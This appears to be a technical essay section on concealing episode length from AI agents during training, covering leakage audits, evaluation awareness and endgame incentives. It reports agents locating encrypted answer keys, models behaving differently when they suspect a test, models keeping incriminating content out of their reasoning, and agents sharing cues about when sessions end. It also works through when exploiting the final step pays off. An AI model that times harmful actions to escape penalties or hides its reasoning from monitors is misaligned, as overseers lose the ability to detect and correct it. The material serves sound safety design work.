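A designer can look for leakage by training a separate program to predict the number of remaining steps, R, from everything the agent sees, including prompts, tool results, notes, file dates and any summaries that survive a reset. The designer records all of this at each step, along with the true value of R.

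The baseline is the probability of R under the stopping rule alone. With q for the predictor's probability and p for the baseline's, the estimated leak in bits is the average over new episodes of

log₂ q(R | everything the agent sees) − log₂ p(R | stopping rule)

If the baseline is exact, an imperfect predictor makes this estimate too low on average. The designer should repeat the comparison with a baseline that also uses the step count, to show how much the other cues add. As with probes, the test episodes must be separate from the training episodes.

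Before trusting a finding of no leakage, the designer should add a cue of known strength and check that the predictor finds it. If the predictor finds an unplanned leak, training it on one source at a time can help locate the cause. Removing one source at a time isn't enough, because two sources may contain the same information. For example, deleting a step counter may not lower the predictor's accuracy if the file names also contain the step number.

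Averaging over steps can make a serious leak look small. Suppose the hazard is 1%, and in half of all episodes the harness prints a cleanup message just before the agent's last action. On average, the message removes only 0.035 bits of uncertainty per step about whether the episode is ending. But an agent in the Last Moment problem could jump whenever it saw the message and earn 0.5 points per episode instead of 0. The designer should also inspect the steps where the predictor is most confident that the episode is ending. If such a message appears in only one episode in a thousand, the audit needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

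The predictor should be at least as capable as the agent. A small program may miss an encoded limit that a language model could decode, and it won't have information about a benchmark's published limits. A copy of the agent's model, trained to predict R, is a better choice. The designer should repeat the audit during training, because a changed policy visits different states and may encounter new cues.

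## Whether hiding the horizon can work against a capable agent

A designer who removes the counters, randomizes the length and audits the setup still faces a general objection, which is that a sufficiently capable agent will work out when the episode ends anyway. The objection has five premises:

1. Every real training episode has a finite limit, and its stopping rule leaves traces.
2. The agent observes enough of those traces.
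3. A more capable agent turns the same traces into a better estimate of the remaining steps.
4. An agent that understands its own training also knows the likely stopping rule.
5. The agent has a reason to act differently near the end.

If all five are true, hiding the horizon only delays the problem until agents become more capable. The argument is strong when episodes have a fixed limit, which an agent can learn and count toward, but much weaker when they end at random.

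### When there is nothing to infer

Suppose the harness makes a random draw after every step to decide whether the episode ends, and the draw doesn't depend on anything the agent sees or does. The agent still learns something about the length as it goes, because a record of 50 steps rules out every length below 50. So perfect concealment can't require the record to be independent of the length. It requires only that the record add nothing to the fact that the episode has lasted until now. If X is everything the agent has observed and K is the number of further steps after step t, the condition is

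P(K = k | X, T ≥ t) = P(K = k | T ≥ t) for every k

When this condition holds, greater capability doesn't help, because the agent has to compute its estimate from X, and no computation can increase the information that X contains about K. Greater capability may help if a log file contains the limit in encoded form, since a stronger agent may be able to decode it.

If an episode has a constant hazard of 1%, meaning a 1% chance of ending at each step, the guess of its remaining length with the smallest average error is 68 steps, and that guess is off by 69 steps on average. An agent that picks a step in advance and, on reaching it, predicts that the episode will end there is right 1% of the time. A perfect reasoner does no better than a simple step counter on either task if both know the hazard.

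Capability matters a great deal when a leak is weak, because a more capable agent can combine more signs. Suppose an episode is equally likely to be short or long, and each of many small signs points to the correct length 60 percent of the time. An agent that follows the majority of 11 independent signs is right 75 percent of the time, and with 101 signs it is right 98 percent of the time. If the signs contained no information, the majority of 101 would be right only half the time. The signs also have to be independent, so ten file dates from the same clock count as one sign.

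A better estimate may still not be good enough to act on. Suppose an action gains g points now and costs c points at the next step, if there is one. If p is the probability that the current step is the last, the action is worthwhile on average only when

p > 1 − g/c

The agent has to be more than 50 percent sure that the episode is ending if the penalty is twice the gain, and more than 99 percent sure if the penalty is 100 times the gain. A large enough penalty therefore makes a weak leak harmless, but no penalty at a later step deters an agent that is certain there are no later steps.

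### Why exact independence is hard to achieve

The random draw is rarely the only thing that can end an episode. Suppose the hazard is 1% per step, but the agent's files fill the disk at step 100 and crash the program. About 37% of episodes would reach that step, and the agent could predict the crash by checking the free disk space. A designer who looked only at the code for the random draw would find a constant hazard and miss the leak.

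Other correlations arise by accident. If the harness also has a time limit, slow tool responses suggest that the episode will have fewer steps. If operators run long tasks on a particular group of machines, the machine's name becomes a cue.

Developers can miss such leaks even when they look for them. Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, after an improved check found three unintended solutions that the original check had missed. In a version with several agents, the improved check found 11. When the company blocked the leaked material and ran those 11 problems again, the agents still solved eight. These leaks revealed answers rather than episode lengths, but they also show that an agent may not need the leak it used.

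An agent can also learn about the end from other agents' episodes. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* reports that in the September 2026 investigation of agents that used a "heartbeat" to time their runs, some agents measured when their sessions ended and warned others which round was probably the last. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that traded answers to a timed test on a public website. The investigators could read the agents' messages but not their private reasoning, so why the agents did this is uncertain. The messages suggest that some agents look for the end of an episode without being told to, and that an agent with no memory of earlier episodes can still learn from them.

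How much agents can learn from such sharing depends on the stopping rule. If every episode has the same number of rounds, every later agent can learn from one accurate message when its episode will end. If the hazard is constant, a complete record of 10,000 earlier episodes would let an agent estimate the hazard to within about 1 percent of its value, but would contain nothing about when the current episode will end.

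### Knowing the rule and knowing the draw

An agent that understands its training may know the stopping rule, but this reveals the length only if the rule is deterministic. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used such a rule in AgentTime. They asked agents to work on each task for three durations, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and set a hidden cutoff at twice the longest one. In this example, the cutoff was 40 minutes even when the agent was asked to work for 1.25 minutes. Across all tasks, 41 runs reached the cutoff. A later model that had read the paper and recognized the task could calculate the cutoff.

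If a random rule decides when the episode ends, an agent that understands the rule still knows only the odds. For example, an agent may know that the episode ends when a die lands on six, but it can't predict the next roll.

The usual reply is that an agent with access to files, logs or code may find the limit directly. That depends on when and where the harness draws the length. If it draws the length at the start, the number exists from the first step, perhaps in a settings file or in the program's memory. Computers also usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, called a seed, so an agent that found the seed and the code could compute the same length.

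A designer can keep the agent from finding the episode's length by randomly deciding after every step whether the episode ends, using a physical source of randomness on a separate machine. The agent then can't find the length because it hasn't been determined yet. AgentTime's setup had part of this protection because the timer ran outside the agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in). The agent could check a clock but couldn't see or change the recorded runtime.

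Some evidence suggests that agents search for facts about the test they are in. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that in two of 1,266 problems, the model suspected a test, worked out which benchmark it was taking and found the answers. Two cases are few, but a published step limit would usually be easier to find than encrypted answers.

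### Recognizing a test

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how it is trained or tested, and whether it is currently in training or in a test. Most of the evidence on it concerns whether models recognize tests, and much of it comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 assesses in detail how the model behaves in unusual and extreme scenarios. The model recognized many of these scenarios as tests of some kind and generally behaved unusually well afterward, according to a passage quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, the model said it thought it was being tested and asked the evaluators to be honest about it, Fortune (2025) reported. Newser's *Creepy Development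 in AI* reports that the model noticed the evaluation in about 13 percent of automated tests.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model remarks on being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. It adds that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on behavior so far.

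Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness of evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. That figure can't be compared directly with the 13 percent for Sonnet 4.5, because the models and tests differ. Transformer reports that Astra wrote about being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rate may be higher, because Astra writes out less of its reasoning.

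A model can recognize a test without being able to estimate its length. For example, it may find a political conversation contrived after two messages but have no idea whether the evaluator has planned five more or fifty. The measures that developers use don't cover length estimation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model considers in its written reasoning how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A model could do this in every test without ever considering how many steps remain.

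Recognizing tests can help an agent estimate an episode's length only if tests and real sessions have different stopping rules. Suppose half of all episodes are tests that always last 50 steps, and the other half are real sessions with a 1% chance of ending at each step. An agent that knows this but can't tell the two apart should, on reaching step 50, put the chance that it is the last step at about 62%. An agent that recognizes tests can be certain that step 50 is the last in a test, and put the chance at 1% in a real session.

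### Evidence closer to an estimate of length

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko raise the question "how much time do I have left?" as part of an agent's situational awareness, but AgentTime doesn't measure whether agents can answer it. In its closest test, agents predict how long a task will take.

Three agents forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks that had no time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median running time in separate runs was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too long, and the typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

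A model that recognizes tests can still judge time poorly. Astra often recognizes tests, but its forecasts of its own running time are typically wrong by a factor of almost three. Those forecasts are of when it would finish, not of an imposed cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recognized tests, and it gave precise but wrong estimates of its remaining tokens.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents can track remaining time. Pairs of models negotiate with a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. In one condition, the agents learn the limit only at the start and must track the time themselves. In another, they also see the remaining seconds at every turn. If agents could track time well, this extra information should make little difference. In a further condition, the agents have no clock and are asked to estimate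 the elapsed and remaining time before acting.

Even this design tests timekeeping under a known limit, not inference about a hidden one.

### Whether the agent has a reason to act

An agent that knows when the episode ends won't necessarily use that knowledge harmfully. For example, partial-episode bootstrapping can remove the reward for exploiting a cutoff without hiding the cutoff. Several Claude models also kept cooperating in the last round of more than half of their games, even though that round was announced as the last.

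AgentTime gives a harmless example of what agents do when they know when a run should end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 158 runs in which they had asked Astra to work for a set time. In 74, the agent spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then deliberately waited. The waiting is a response to the stated duration and can waste time, but the researchers don't treat it as evidence that the agent was evading oversight.

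It is harder to show that training has removed a harmful motive. The obvious test is to announce the last step and see whether the agent misbehaves, but a model that recognizes the test may behave well only for that reason and act differently in a real session with a known end. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, given that it was more aware of being evaluated. The same doubt applies to a test that finds no endgame effect.

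Reading a model's reasoning helps less than it used to. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. So a model that never mentions the last step in its reasoning may still have taken it into account.

OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" only when a model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. Similarly, a model can remark that it is on the last step without letting that affect its behavior.

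Records of ordinary use could provide better evidence. Users sometimes say that a request is their last, and some real sessions have visible limits. A developer could compare an agent's behavior before and after such announcements with its behavior at the same point in similar sessions that continued. Because these sessions weren't designed as tests, a model has less reason to treat them as tests, although a suspicious model might still do so.

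### An agent that has read its training code

Suppose an agent works alone and has read all of its own training code. Each episode has a 1% chance of ending after every step, and a cap ends it at step 1,000 if it is still running. Nothing else can end the episode. A separate machine makes each random draw that decides whether the episode ends, and only when the harness needs it. The agent counts its steps perfectly and knows that the code it read is the code now running.

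From the first step, the agent knows the hazard, the cap, the number of elapsed steps and the probability of every possible length, but it can't know the realized length because the machine hasn't made the later draws yet.

| Step | Episodes per million that get this far | Chance that this step is the last | Chance of reaching step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 500 | 6,637 | 1% | 0.66% |
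| 900 | 119 | 1% | 37% |
| 990 | 48 | 1% | 90% |
| 999 | 44 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 100% | 100% |

For the first several hundred steps, the cap adds almost nothing to what the agent could infer from the hazard alone. By step 900, the agent knows that it has at most 100 steps left, which could matter when it decides whether to start a long piece of work. At step 999, it knows that at most one more step will follow, with a 99 percent chance that it will. Only at step 1,000 can the agent be certain that it is on the last step.

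The sooner a penalty follows an action, the longer the agent must wait before it can safely exploit the end of the episode. If the penalty comes at the next step, the agent is sure to avoid it only by acting at step 1,000. If the penalty comes ten steps later, the agent is sure to avoid it by acting at step 991 or later. Before step 991, its chance of avoiding that delayed penalty is only about 10 percent.

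Concealment works very well here on average, because the agent almost never reaches a step it can recognize as the last. Concealment fails completely in the 44 episodes per million that reach step 1,000.

Understanding the code also makes the most difference in those rare episodes. There is only about a 35 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 training episodes will reach the cap, so an agent that learns only from reward would probably treat step 1,000 like step 999. An agent that has read the code can reason about step 1,000 without having reached it, and the designer may have no record of what the agent does there.

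If episodes have a maximum length, the hazard (the probability that an episode ends at a given step, once it has reached that step) must be 1 at the last possible step, whatever probability distribution the designer chooses. An agent that knows the termination rule and the step count will recognize that step. Raising the cap only makes episodes that reach it rarer.

Because capped episodes are so rare, the designer can also use precautions that take a lot of work. For example, the harness could hold the agent's last actions until a person had reviewed them. If the reviewer could reliably spot harmful actions, an agent that had read about the review in the code would have no reason to wait for step 1,000, even though the cap would still be visible.

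A little doubt about the code can matter too. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the current harness has no cap at step 1,000 and keeps the same 1 percent hazard. At that step, it should put the chance of an immediate end at about 90 percent. That justifies an action whose later penalty is twice the gain, but not one whose penalty is 100 times the gain. Hiding the horizon can therefore still deter actions with severe later penalties, even at the cap, if the agent has a good reason to doubt that the cap applies.

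With two self-interested agents, reading the code could do more harm. If each knows that the other has read it, the cap can become common knowledge, and backward induction then gives both a reason to defect from the first step.
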